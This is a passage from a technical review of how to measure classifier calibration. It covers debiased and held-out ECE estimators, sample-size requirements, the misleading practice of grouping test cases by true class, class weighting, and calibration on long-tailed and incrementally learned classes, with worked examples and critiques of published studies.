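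Roelofs and colleagues tested the debiased estimator on simulated data with a known calibration error. In one simulation, they modelled the confidences on a 110-layer ResNet, made the model perfectly calibrated and drew test sets of 200 cases. Ordinary ECE with fifteen bins was consistently large, even though the true error was zero. Across their experiments, the debiased estimator was more accurate than their own sweep method for calibrated models and less accurate for miscalibrated ones. The debiased estimator therefore seems the better choice after recalibration, when little true error remains.

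### Correcting absolute gaps

Most published scores use absolute gaps, for which the bias depends on the unknown true gap. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call the cause folding. The estimated gap varies around its true value, and if some of that range lies on the other side of zero, taking the absolute value folds it back and raises the average. If the estimate is normally distributed around a true gap e with standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is

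σ√(2/π) · exp(−e²/(2σ²)) + e · [2Φ(e/σ) − 1],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When e is 0, this is the noise floor. When e is several times σ, it is almost equal to e, so chance hardly inflates large, well-measured errors. For a class with 25 predictions at confidence 0.8 and a true accuracy of 0.75, the expected measured gap is about 0.080. A calibrated class of the same size has 0.064, so the raw score barely distinguishes them.

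Sadatsafavi and colleagues offer two kinds of correction:

- The plug-in method treats the observed gap as if it were the true one, calculates how much folding would add to it, and subtracts that amount.
- The inversion method searches for the true gap that would produce the observed gap on average. If the observed gap is below the noise floor, the corrected gap is zero.

If a class has 18 of 25 predictions right at confidence 0.8, the raw gap is 0.080. The plug-in method reduces it to about 0.062, and inversion reduces it to about 0.044. The plug-in method corrects too little for small errors because the observed gap is already inflated. The authors apply these corrections along a smooth calibration curve instead of in bins. Their preferred version, global inversion, shrinks the whole curve by a single factor.

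One test used data from a trial of 40,830 heart attack patients and a model that predicts death within 30 days. The model was fitted to 8,830 patients and well calibrated. On 500 new patients its average error was 0.0130, hardly above the noise floor of 0.0120. On 32,000 patients its error fell to 0.0044. Global inversion gave 0.0067 on the small sample and 0.0039 on the large one, so it removed most, but not all, of the dependence on sample size.

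In simulations with perfectly calibrated models, global inversion cut the average measured error by half to two thirds, depending on the smoothing method. For miscalibrated models, it reduced the bias but hardly changed the typical distance between a single estimate and the true value. Corrections like this don't remove random error, so the calibration error of a small class remains hard to measure.

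### Bootstrap intervals for each class

An interval shows how uncertain a class's error estimate is. The bootstrap resamples the class's test cases with replacement and recomputes the error, often 1,000 times. The middle 90% or 95% of the results form the interval. Kumar and colleagues used 1,000 resamples for the 90% intervals in their ImageNet experiment.

The ordinary bootstrap gives misleading intervals for absolute gaps. Absolute values are taken again in every resample, which pushes the interval upwards. Because an average of absolute values is almost never zero, the interval excludes zero even for a calibrated model. Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying the correction inside every resample, so that some results can be exactly zero, but they have not yet tested how often such intervals contain the true value.

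For a single class, it is easier to put an interval around the signed gap, accuracy minus confidence, than around the absolute gap, whose distribution is folded at zero. With 18 of 25 right at confidence 0.8, the signed gap is −0.08 and a 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.10. These 25 cases are too few to tell whether the class is badly overconfident or somewhat underconfident. The signed gap also misses errors that cancel within the class, such as overconfidence at 0.9 and underconfidence at 0.6.

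### Estimating the error on held-out cases

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) explain the upward bias differently in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*. They proved that computing binned ECE is equivalent to fitting a recalibration function to the test labels and measuring how far it moves the test predictions. Any function fitted to a small sample also fits its noise, so the measured distance is too large.

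The usual cure for overfitting is to evaluate on cases that played no part in the fit. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, do this for absolute calibration errors. For a two-class model that gives probability p to the positive class, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the test set into five parts.
2. Fit a recalibration function on four of them.
3. For each case in the fifth part, check whether the function raises or lowers p.
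4. If it raises p, record the outcome (1 or 0) minus p. If it lowers p, record p minus the outcome.
5. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average everything recorded.

The estimate depends only on the direction of the correction. Suppose the model gives 0.8 where the true frequency is 0.7. If the function lowers the probability, the recorded values average 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, which is the true error. If it wrongly raises the probability, they average −0.1. The expected estimate therefore never exceeds the true error, and it is zero for a calibrated model. A single estimate can still be too high by chance.

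With several classes, V-ECE applies the same idea to the whole probability vector, so it estimates the full calibration error without binning the vectors. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, where global ECE was 0, the full calibration error is 0.08. This is the sum of the absolute errors in all three probabilities, averaged over the images.

Berta and colleagues tested the method on 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers for tabular data. For each classifier, they fitted a model that predicts the true class frequencies from the classifier's probabilities, then drew new labels from that model so that they knew the true calibration error. In the multiclass tests, V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators and was too high in only 5 to 10% of the trials. The only existing multiclass method, a kernel estimator, was too high in 99%.

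The advantage was smaller with two classes. For the absolute error, V-ECE was statistically tied with ordinary ECE using fifteen equal-count bins, and a variant with a simpler recalibration function did slightly better than both. Most estimators fitted on the evaluation cases were too high in 69 to 98% of the trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the held-out ones.

V-ECE tends to underestimate the error instead. Its median estimate was 84% of the true absolute error with two classes and 72% with several. The classifiers had at most 26 classes and test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the method would work on ImageNet's thousand classes.

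V-ECE can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which add up to the total. For models with more than two classes, the split covers only the top prediction. If all classes are pooled, both parts would be 0 in the 1,000-image example because every confidence is 0.8. Computing V-ECE separately for the images labelled A and those labelled B should give overconfidence of 0.1 for A and underconfidence of 0.1 for B.

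A held-out estimate of calibration error needs enough cases in each class. Suppose a class has 25 predictions at 0.8 with a true accuracy of 0.75, and recalibration sets the confidence for each held-out group of five to the accuracy on the other 20. The true error is 0.05, but the held-out estimate would average only about 0.02 because recalibration would often move the confidence in the wrong direction. Raw ECE would average about 0.08. For small classes, raw ECE therefore overstates the calibration error and the held-out estimate understates it.

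### How many cases a class needs

Suppose a class has a stated confidence of 0.8 and a true accuracy of 0.75. A test at the 5% level should detect this five-point gap with a probability of 80%. The number of predictions needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.05]² ≈ 530.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 246 predictions, the margin of error would be ±0.05, equal to the gap, so the test would miss the gap about half the time.

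Checking many classes requires a stricter level for each, or some calibrated classes will fail by chance. Dividing the 5% by the number of classes keeps the probability of any false alarm at 5% or less. This gives the following numbers of predictions per class for a five-point gap:

| Confidence | True accuracy | One class | Each of 10 | Each of 100 | Each of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 780 | 1,330 | 1,860 | 2,390 |
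| 0.8 | 0.75 | 530 | 880 | 1,230 | 1,580 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 180 | 300 | 410 | 520 |

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, which is enough to test per-class calibration at confidences of 0.8 and above. With a thousand classes, the same test at a confidence of 0.8 would need about 1.6 million images in total. Even when testing only one class, the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy that can be detected reliably is about 12 points with CIFAR-100's 100 images per class, and about 24 points with 25 ImageNet images.

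These numbers are for a single gap per class. Detecting a five-point gap in each bin of a reliability diagram with five equally filled bins takes five times as many predictions, or about 2,600 for one class at confidences around 0.8.

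## Why grouping test cases by their true class misleads

Some studies compute a class's calibration error only on the test cases that truly belong to it. For "toad", for example, they compare confidence with accuracy only on images that show toads. The resulting error can be very large even for a perfectly calibrated model, and it can have the wrong sign.

The 1,000 images from earlier, all with confidence 0.8, show both problems:

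| Class | Accuracy when the model predicts the class | Accuracy on images that belong to the class |
|---|---|---|
| A | 140/200 = 0.70 | 140/210 = 0.67 |
| B | 180/200 = 0.90 | 180/260 = 0.69 |
| C | 480/600 = 0.80 | 480/530 = 0.91 |

The classifier is underconfident when it answers "B" and calibrated when it answers "C", but grouping by the true class makes it look overconfident about B and underconfident about C, by 11 points each. The last column is recall, the share of a class's images that the classifier labels correctly. Confidence is not meant to match recall, because a user who sees "C, 80%" does not yet know the image's true class.

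### The gap that a calibrated model shows

The distortion is easiest to calculate with two classes. Suppose a model gives each patient a probability S of having a disease, and let Y be 1 for patients who have it (the positives) and 0 for those who don't. Among the positives, every bin has a disease frequency of 1. The gap in each bin is therefore 1 minus the average probability, and the total error is 1 − E[S | Y = 1] however the bins are drawn.

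If S is calibrated, a share s of the patients with S = s have the disease, so

E[S | Y = 1] = E[S·Y]/π = E[S²]/π.

The first step is the definition of a conditional average, and the second uses calibration to replace Y by S. The average gap on the positives is therefore

1 − E[S²]/π,

and on the negatives it is (π − E[S²])/(1 − π).

A calibrated score averages π, so E[S²] = π² + Var(S), and the gap on the positives becomes 1 − π − Var(S)/π. The gap is zero only if the variance is π(1 − π), which requires every probability to be 0 or 1 and every prediction to be correct. A calibrated model's gap therefore depends on how rare the disease is and how well the model separates the patients.

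Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and four forecasters assign the following probabilities. The calibrated forecaster in the second row assigns a probability of 0.52 to 100 patients, 52 of whom have the disease, and 0.02 to the other 900, 18 of whom have it.

| Probabilities given | ECE | Gap on the 70 positives | Gap on the 930 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to everyone | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
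| 0.52 to 100 patients, 0.02 to 900 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 to everyone | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 to everyone | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The forecaster who gives everyone the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has a gap of 93 points on the positives, while the one who tells every patient they almost certainly have the disease has the best score on the positives and the worst ECE.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proves that, for a calibrated model, the gap on the positives multiplied by the base rate equals the gap on the negatives multiplied by one minus the base rate. With a base rate of 7%, the gap on the positives must be about 13 times the gap on the negatives. A calibrated model should therefore have a much larger gap on the rare class.

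### The forecaster's dilemma

Weather and economic forecasters face the same problem when the public judges them only after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) observe in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that under this practice "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". The dilemma is that an honest forecaster is judged worse than one who exaggerates.

They demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated observations. A perfect forecaster predicted the true mean of the distribution behind each observation, while an "extremist" always added 2.5 to that mean. Over all observations, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as high, 6.96 against 0.67. On the largest 5% of observations, however, the extremist's error was lower, 1.61 against 2.12.

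One can group cases by forecast and look at the outcomes, or group them by outcome and look at the forecasts. Calibration is a condition on the first grouping only, so Lerch and colleagues advise against any grouping by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that predicts sales. The predicted rates are all above zero, so every item that sold nothing that day was over-forecast, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

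Weighting test cases by their outcome has a similar effect to selecting them by outcome. A proper scoring rule multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome is no longer proper. The forecaster gets the best expected score by multiplying the true probabilities by the weights and rescaling the results to sum to one. Scoring only the positives gives the negatives a weight of zero, so the best forecast is a 100% probability of the positive class for every case.

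The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulations, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases when the signal was strong enough. This agrees with the formula above, in which the gap on the positives shrinks as the model separates the patients better.

### Twenty-five conditions in intensive care

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) groups cases by true class. It uses data on intensive-care patients from MIMIC, a public collection of hospital data. Its three models predict which of 25 conditions a patient has, one from health records, one from chest X-rays, and one, MedFuse, from both. The paper defines the error of a class as a gap among the cases for which the model predicts that class, much like the per-class parts of top-label ECE. But it estimates this error from the cases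 whose true label is that class.

Its condition 20 is "other upper respiratory disease". The paper's list of conditions gives a prevalence of 6.29% in the training set, so the health-record model can be compared with a forecaster who gives everyone that figure (errors in percentage points):

| | Overall ECE | Error on positives | Error on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-record model | 0.98 | 91.94 | 6.23 |
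| 6.29% for everyone | 0 | 93.71 | 6.29 |

The model predicted roughly the base rate for every patient, averaging about 8% for those with the condition and about 6% for the others. It separated the two groups poorly, but its overall ECE of 0.98 is consistent with good calibration.

For a calibrated model, the error on the negatives divided by the sum of both errors equals the prevalence. For condition 20, this ratio is 6.23/98.17, or 6.3%. For the health-record model, the ratio is within 1.4 points of the training prevalence for 23 of the 25 conditions. The exceptions are essential hypertension (48.5% against a prevalence of 44.1%) and respiratory failure (31.1% against 28.4%). This check is weaker than a test of calibration, since it mostly tests whether the average probability matches the prevalence. Still, it means that the imbalance between the two errors, which the paper presents as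 the main symptom of miscalibration, is about what the prevalence alone would produce.

The exact formula 1 − E[S²]/π fits only the rarer conditions in this study. The error compares accuracy with confidence in the predicted answer, so for common conditions, probabilities above and below 0.5 can fall in the same bin, where their gaps between accuracy and confidence partly cancel.

For conduction disorders of the heart, adding X-rays to the health records cut the error on the positives from 87.20 to 41.64 but raised the ordinary ECE from 1.09 to 2.32. The improvement was in the AUROC, which rose from 0.627 to 0.824. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance.

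### What the study found and what stands

Lechuga López and colleagues instead conclude from these numbers that a low overall ECE conceals severe miscalibration of the rarer class, mainly through overconfident positive predictions. They also tested selective prediction, in which the model abstains on uncertain cases and refers them to a doctor. Conditions with a larger calibration error on positive cases gained less from it, and this held for three ways of combining records and X-rays. They therefore recommend using this error as an early warning. They limit their conclusions to this task and dataset and do not claim to have shown a cause.

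The association may well be useful, because a large error on the positives identifies conditions that are rare and hard to detect. But it does not show that positive predictions are overconfident. A model that gives patients with a condition an average probability of 8% can hardly have flagged many of them. Testing for overconfidence, as the paper defines it, would mean checking the patients whom the model flagged. The paper varies the bins, but that does not address the problem, because for rare conditions the error on the positives is the same with any bins.

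The problem does not affect the ordinary ECE of each condition, because each condition is a separate yes-or-no question and its ECE already measures calibration for that condition. These scores range from 0.55 to 2.77 points for the health-record model, from 0.68 to 4.50 for MedFuse and from 3.03 to 18.90 for the X-ray model. The X-ray model is badly calibrated for some conditions, and worst for essential hypertension. The finding that combining the two sources does not reliably improve calibration still holds. MedFuse had a higher average AUROC than the health-record model (0.739 against 0.681), but also a higher average ECE (2.08 against 1.42).

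The finding that selective prediction failed also remains valid. For the health-record model, the average AUROC was 0.681 on all patients, but the selective AUROC, which summarises results over a range of abstention thresholds, was 0.625. The selective AUROC was lower than the ordinary AUROC for all five basic models in the study.

However, this drop can occur without miscalibration. The calibrated forecaster that gives 0.52 to 100 patients and 0.02 to 900 has an AUROC of 0.85. If it abstains on the most uncertain tenth of its predictions, those closest to 0.5, it drops exactly the 100 patients at highest risk. The remaining 900 all have the same probability, so the AUROC falls to 0.50, even though accuracy rises from 93.4% to 98%. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana, 2022) developed a rejection rule aimed at the AUROC and found that it achieved a higher AUROC than rules built for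 accuracy.

Several of the study's results fit this explanation. For acute cerebrovascular disease, with a prevalence of 8%, the health-record model had a high AUROC of 0.873 and an ECE of only 1.08, but a selective AUROC of 0.569. For acute renal failure, with a prevalence of 32%, selective prediction raised the AUROC from 0.724 to 0.772. The X-ray model's AUROC on hypertension also rose, from 0.611 to 0.637, despite an ECE of 18.90. Hypertension affects 44% of the patients, so its most uncertain cases are not simply those at highest risk.

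### How class weighting exploits the score

Class weighting is a common response to rare classes. It penalizes errors on rare-class cases more heavily by multiplying their training loss by a larger factor. This usually worsens calibration, but grouping test cases by true class makes calibration appear to improve.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, worked out the size of the effect. Suppose the positives have weight β, the negatives have weight 1 − β, and the loss is otherwise strictly proper. If the true probability is p, the loss is lowest when the model reports

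s = βp / (βp + (1 − β)(1 − p)).

This is the rule from the forecaster's dilemma, applied to two outcomes. Practitioners often choose weights that give both classes the same total influence, which for a base rate of 7% means β = 0.93. With these weights, the forecaster who gave every patient 0.07 would give every patient 0.50. The one who gave 0.52 and 0.02 would give 0.94 and 0.21, so the gap on the positives would fall from 0.61 to 0.25 while ECE rose from 0 to 0.22. The patients' ranking would not change, so neither would the AUROC.

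Caplin and colleagues tested the formula with a deep network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 112,120 images of which fewer than 2% were positive. They trained it with β at 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Its probabilities were calibrated only at 0.5, where both classes have equal weight, and became worse as β grew. The errors closely followed the formula, so reversing it brought the probabilities back near the diagonal:

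p = (1 − β)s / ((1 − β)s + β(1 − s)).

This correction requires only the weight used in training, so it needs no held-out data. It assumes that the network is otherwise well calibrated, which an overfitted network may not be.

Lechuga López and colleagues gave positive labels of rare conditions more weight in their intensive-care study. The error on the positives fell, but MedFuse's average ECE rose from 2.08 to 4.88. They acknowledge that weighting may only move error to the negatives. Average selective AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.764, although they describe the gains as small and rarely significant for individual conditions. It may have risen because weighting pushes the probabilities of patients likely to have a condition from around 0.5 towards 1, where the model no longer abstains on them.

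The effect can be much larger. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) predicted past heart attacks from a health survey of 442,067 people, 5.68% of whom had had one. They trained classical models, such as logistic regression and boosted trees, with class weights. These models had an ECE between 0.234 and 0.291, so their probabilities were off by more than 20 percentage points on average. Refitting two of them without weights reduced their ECE to 0.0031 and 0.0019. Isotonic recalibration brought every model's ECE to 0.005 or less without changing how well it ranked people. These were not deep networks, but the formula for the distortion does not depend on the type of model.

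Resampling, which balances the classes by adding or removing training cases, has a similar effect. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared several such methods on five datasets with two kinds of tree ensemble. Every family of methods raised ECE. AUROC and F1 (which combines precision and recall) held steady or improved slightly, so the increase in calibration error does not show up in those two scores.

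### The stratified Brier score and rare positives

There are good reasons to look at the rare positives separately. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, point out that when events are rare, one kind of mistake is typically worse than the other, and that experts use the probabilities to make decisions. They found that models gave minority-class cases probabilities that were too low, even when overall calibration seemed good. They proposed averaging many models, each calibrated on a balanced random sample, and reported much better results on the minority class with little effect on overall calibration.

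A calibrated model also gives the positives an average probability well below 1, so low probabilities on the minority class are not in themselves a fault. But an overall score can be good even when performance on rare cases is poor. A forecaster who gives every patient a 0.07 probability of disease has a Brier score of only 0.065 (computed on that probability alone), because the 93% of patients without the disease are easy to score well on.

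The stratified Brier score, which Wallace and Dahabreh introduced, separates the two groups. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, define its parts as the average of (1 − S)² over the positives and the average of S² over the negatives. For three of the four forecasters, these are:

| Probabilities given | Positives | Negatives | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
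| 0.07 to everyone | 0.865 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| 0.52 to 100 patients, 0.02 to 900 | 0.418 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.50 to everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The part for the positives correctly shows that the second forecaster is much more useful than the first, but it also ranks the third above both, although that forecaster uses no information about the patients and is badly calibrated. Only the overall score, which weights the parts by the size of each group, is proper. Anyone who reports the part for the positives should therefore also report the part for the negatives and the overall score.

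The stratified score can't measure calibration, although Lane describes it as capturing class-specific calibration. Prati and Johari show that its two parts do not depend on how common each class is, as long as the model scores each class in the same way. This makes them convenient for comparing datasets with different prevalence, but calibration does depend on prevalence. If the second forecaster moved to a hospital with twice as many positives and the same number of negatives, the group given 0.52 would contain 104 positives and 48 negatives. The disease would occur in 68% of the group, so 0.52 would be far too low, but neither part of the score would change.

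If missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, it is simpler to keep the calibrated probabilities and lower the threshold for acting on them. By the rule from the first section, a hospital that considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm should examine every patient whose predicted probability of disease is above 0.1. With the second forecaster's probabilities, it would examine 100 of the 1,000 patients and find 52 of the 70 who have the disease.

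## How uneven calibration is across datasets and architectures

The per-class errors described so far come mostly from studies of single networks. Gupta and Ramdas studied a ResNet-50, for example, and Nixon and colleagues studied a ResNet-110. Other groups have compared many more networks and datasets, but most of their scores pool the classes or group the test images by true class. These scores still give some information about single classes if we allow for the noise floor and the distortion from grouping by true class.

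### Balanced image sets

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, set out to find which classes a network is overconfident about and which it is underconfident about. They removed the absolute value from ECE:

Miscalibration score = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · (confₘ − accₘ)

Without the absolute value, the sum is the average confidence minus the accuracy, whatever the bins, so a positive score means overconfidence. They calculated the score on the images of each true class, which makes a class's score the average confidence on its images minus its recall. They also computed an ordinary ECE for each class on the same images and averaged these, weighting by class size. The table compares that average with the pooled ECE for some of their networks, before and after temperature scaling (all in percent).

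| Dataset and network | Test images per class | Pooled, before | By class, before | Pooled, after | By class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 1,000 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 100 | 13.4 | 16.1 | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 50 at most | 2.2 | 13.4 | 0.9 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ConvMixer | 50 at most | 17.4 | 25.1 | 8.9 | 16.2 |

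On CIFAR-10, the pooled and per-class calibration errors are almost equal before recalibration because the networks were overconfident on nearly every class, so little error cancels when classes are pooled. Temperature scaling removed 85% of the DenseNet's pooled error but only 62% of its per-class error, and most of what remains comes from overconfidence on some classes and underconfidence on others. With 1,000 images per class, chance alone would produce a per-class error of roughly two to three points. The DenseNet's 4.3 is above that range, but the ResNet's 2.6 may not be.

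The much higher ImageNet figures are mostly noise. For a class with 50 test images, spread over the bins much as in the earlier ImageNet example, a calibrated network would still have a measured calibration error of about 12 points on average. The Vision Transformer's 13.4 points is only slightly higher, and it did not fall when temperature scaling more than halved the pooled error.

Some published figures are also inconsistent. Splitting the cases in a bin by any property can never lower the calibration error, yet a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is reported to have an error of 3.5 by class and 3.7 pooled after temperature scaling. Either the two errors were computed with different bins or one of them is wrong. Grouping by true class also adds error wherever recall differs between classes.

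Jung, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling of Class-wise Training Losses for Post-hoc Calibration*, inferred uneven calibration across classes from the loss of each class. They added one layer to a trained Wide ResNet, fitted it to the three classes with the highest loss, and tracked the loss of every class. These losses differed widely at the start. Later, the total loss returned to an earlier value, but the class losses were closer together and the pooled ECE was lower. The researchers concluded that unequal losses cause miscalibration, and that some classes are overconfident and others underconfident.

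The conclusion does not follow, because a calibrated network also has unequal losses. Its expected log-loss is 0.67 on images where it splits its probability 60–40 between two classes, and 0.10 on images where it gives one class 98%. A class of hard images will therefore have a high loss even if every probability is correct. Jung and colleagues report only the pooled ECE, so their experiment shows that the class losses and the pooled ECE moved together in their runs, but not which classes were overconfident.

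### Why frequent classes gain higher logits

In long-tailed data, a few classes (the head) hold most of the training examples and many others (the tail) have only a few each. Researchers usually build such a set from a balanced one by discarding training images until the class sizes fall off exponentially, and they leave the test set balanced. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest.

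The last layer of a network adds a constant, the bias, to the logit of each class. When the bias of class k rises slightly, the average log-loss changes at the rate

(average predicted probability of class k) − (share of training examples in class k).

Training therefore keeps raising the bias of a frequent class until the network's average probability for the class matches its share of the data. Bayes' rule gives the same result for the whole logit. Up to a constant that is the same for all classes, the best logit for an image x is

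zₖ = log P(x | class k) + log(share of class k).

At an imbalance ratio of 100, the second term adds ln 100, or about 4.6, more to the logit of the largest class than to that of the smallest. An image that fits both classes equally well therefore gets a probability of 0.99 for the largest class and 0.01 for the smallest.

These probabilities are correct as long as the classes keep their training proportions. On a balanced test set they are wrong, and in opposite directions for head and tail. Suppose there are two classes, with ten times as many training examples in the head as in the tail. Images come in two kinds. The first kind makes up 95% of the head class and 40% of the tail class, and the second kind makes up the rest. A network that has learned the training data perfectly answers "head" with confidence 0.96 on the first kind and "tail" with confidence 0.55 on the second. On a test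 set with 100 images of each class, this happens:

| Group of test images | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network answers "head" | 135 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Network answers "tail" | 65 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Truly head | 100 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Truly tail | 100 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

When examples are grouped by predicted class, which is what a user sees, "head" predictions are overconfident by 26 points and "tail" predictions are quite underconfident. When examples are grouped by true class, the tail instead appears overconfident by 11 points.

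The effect grows quickly with the imbalance. Between two classes, the odds that the network gives the head class must be divided by the imbalance ratio to be right on a balanced test set. A probability of 0.9 for the head class should be 0.47 at a ratio of 10 and 0.08 at a ratio of 100. A probability of 0.9 for the tail class should be 0.99 or higher in both cases, so underconfidence about the tail can grow much less.

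A single temperature can't fix this, because in the example one answer's confidence has to fall from 0.96 to 0.70 while the other's has to rise from 0.55 to 0.92.

### Measurements on long-tailed data

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, trained five networks on CIFAR-100 and on two long-tailed versions of it, CIFAR-100-LT, with imbalance ratios of 10 and 100. Their pooled ECE, in percent and with fifteen bins, was as follows:

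| Network | Balanced | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 100, temperature scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.6 | 19.5 | 48.6 | 44.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.9 | 19.1 | 45.8 | 40.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.6 | 19.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 |
| ViT-S | 8.0 | 19.1 | 50.2 | 46.4 |
| ViT-B | 10.8 | 24.1 | 52.5 | 49.2 |

The average rises from 9% to 20% and then to 49%. These increases are too large to be due to chance, since the noise floor of a pooled score on 10,000 test images is around one point. Architecture made much less difference. The five networks are within about seven points of one another at each level of imbalance.

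Temperature scaling removed about 30% of the calibration error on the balanced set, but only 2% at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 9% at a ratio of 100. This is partly because the held-out data used to fit the temperature was also skewed towards the head classes. A network that is nearly calibrated on that mix needs little correction there, so the fitted temperature barely improves calibration on a balanced test set.

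These scores pool all the classes, so they do not show how calibration differs between head and tail classes. When Chakraborty and colleagues sorted the predictions by confidence, the largest gaps were among the least confident predictions on the balanced data and in the middle of the range on the long-tailed data. They attribute the mid-range gaps to classes of medium frequency, which they say produce many moderately confident mistakes. This is plausible, but a plot sorted by confidence cannot confirm it because it also pools the classes.

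Their results for ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, are unreliable. Before recalibration, four of the five networks have the same ECE on ImageNet-LT as on the balanced ImageNet (3.71, 2.61, 2.61 and 5.77%), and the fifth differs in one digit. The long-tailed table probably repeats the balanced figures by mistake.

Jung and colleagues measured a smaller effect in 2023. Before recalibration, the pooled ECE of four networks was 4 to 6% on CIFAR-10 and 9 to 21% on a long-tailed version. On CIFAR-100 it was 16 to 21%, and on the long-tailed version it was 30 to 42% for three of the networks. For the fourth, a Wide ResNet, the paper gives 9.11% on both long-tailed sets, and one of these figures is almost certainly a copying error. Part of the increase comes from training set size rather than imbalance. The long-tailed sets have only about 10,000 training images, compared with 50,000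 in the originals, and a network can overfit a small set more easily.

### Classes learned in stages

In class-incremental learning, a system has to learn new classes after its initial training, without going back to all the old data. The usual approach, replay, mixes a small set of stored old examples with the new ones. Networks trained this way forget much of what they learned earlier, but their confidence does not fall to match.

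Yun, Choi and Han (2026), in *MT-CC*, measured this on three image sets. A 32-layer ResNet learned CIFAR-10 in five stages of two classes and CIFAR-100 in ten stages of ten. An 18-layer ResNet learned Tiny-ImageNet in ten stages of twenty. They followed the classes of the first stage to the end and averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | After first stage: accuracy, confidence | Midway | After last stage | Final gap |
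|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8%, 96.1% | 72.7%, 92.1% | 20.4%, 91.4% | 71 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6%, 92.6% | 42.4%, 79.1% | 30.8%, 75.1% | 44 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 70.6%, 88.5% | 9.1%, 68.7% | 4.7%, 69.8% | 65 points |

On CIFAR-10, the network was slightly underconfident about its first two classes at the start, but by the end it was wrong on four fifths of their images, with an average confidence of 91%. On CIFAR-100, the older groups of classes generally ended with larger calibration gaps than the newest group, and the gaps grew at different rates.

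Because the images are grouped by true class, a calibrated network could also show part of each gap, but not a gap of 71 points here. The first two classes make up a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test set, so to balance them, accuracy on the other eight would have to exceed confidence by almost 18 points on average. That is impossible if confidence there is also around 90%. Chance could shift the accuracy on the 2,000 test images in the first two classes by only about a point.

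The grouping matters for deciding which answers to distrust. When the network misclassifies an image of an old class, it most likely assigns it to a recent one, because the recent classes dominate the training data. In the last stage on CIFAR-10, the network trains on nearly 5,000 images of each new class but only about 25 of each old class, drawn from a memory of 200 images. The imbalance ratio is almost 200, so learning in stages is a severe version of the long-tailed problem. Users would probably see a confident answer that wrongly names a recent class.

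Calibration was better with a larger memory, as we would expect from this explanation. On ImageNet, split into ten stages of 100 classes, the pooled ECE averaged 30% with a memory of 5,000 images, 22% with 10,000 and 16% with 20,000.

Yun and colleagues also found errors of opposite sign when they grouped predictions without using the true classes. They trained a small network to sort predictions into two groups from the classifier's outputs, including the difference between its two highest logits (the logit margin) and the total probability it gave to new classes. After the last stage on CIFAR-100, they used an existing method for this setting to fit one temperature, which they applied to all predictions. One group was still overconfident and the other was underconfident. Because the groups depend only on the classifier's outputs, this is the study's strongest evidence that large errors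 cancel in the pooled score.

A comparison with ordinary training shows that the unevenness comes from learning the classes in stages. The CIFAR-100 predictions were sorted into ten equal groups by logit margin, and the best temperature was found for each group. For a network that had learned all hundred classes together, the best temperature stayed close to 2 in every group. For the network that had learned in stages, it rose from 1.6 at the lowest margins to 3.8 at the highest. A single temperature reduced the first network's pooled ECE to 0.9%, while the best single-temperature method left the second with an average ECE of 6.0%.

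Even the pooled ECE of 6.0% after recalibration overstates the improvement. A single temperature cut pooled ECE by 78%, from 27.6%, but cut classwise-ECE by only 30%, from 1.35% to 0.94%. Some of the remaining classwise error is noise, but a correction that treats old and new classes alike will always leave much of the difference in calibration error between them.

Calibration also depends on the starting point of training. With a Vision Transformer instead of the ResNet, accuracy on CIFAR-100 averaged 91% over the stages instead of 56%, and the pooled ECE before recalibration was 6.2%. A network that forgets less makes fewer errors, which leaves less room for overconfidence.

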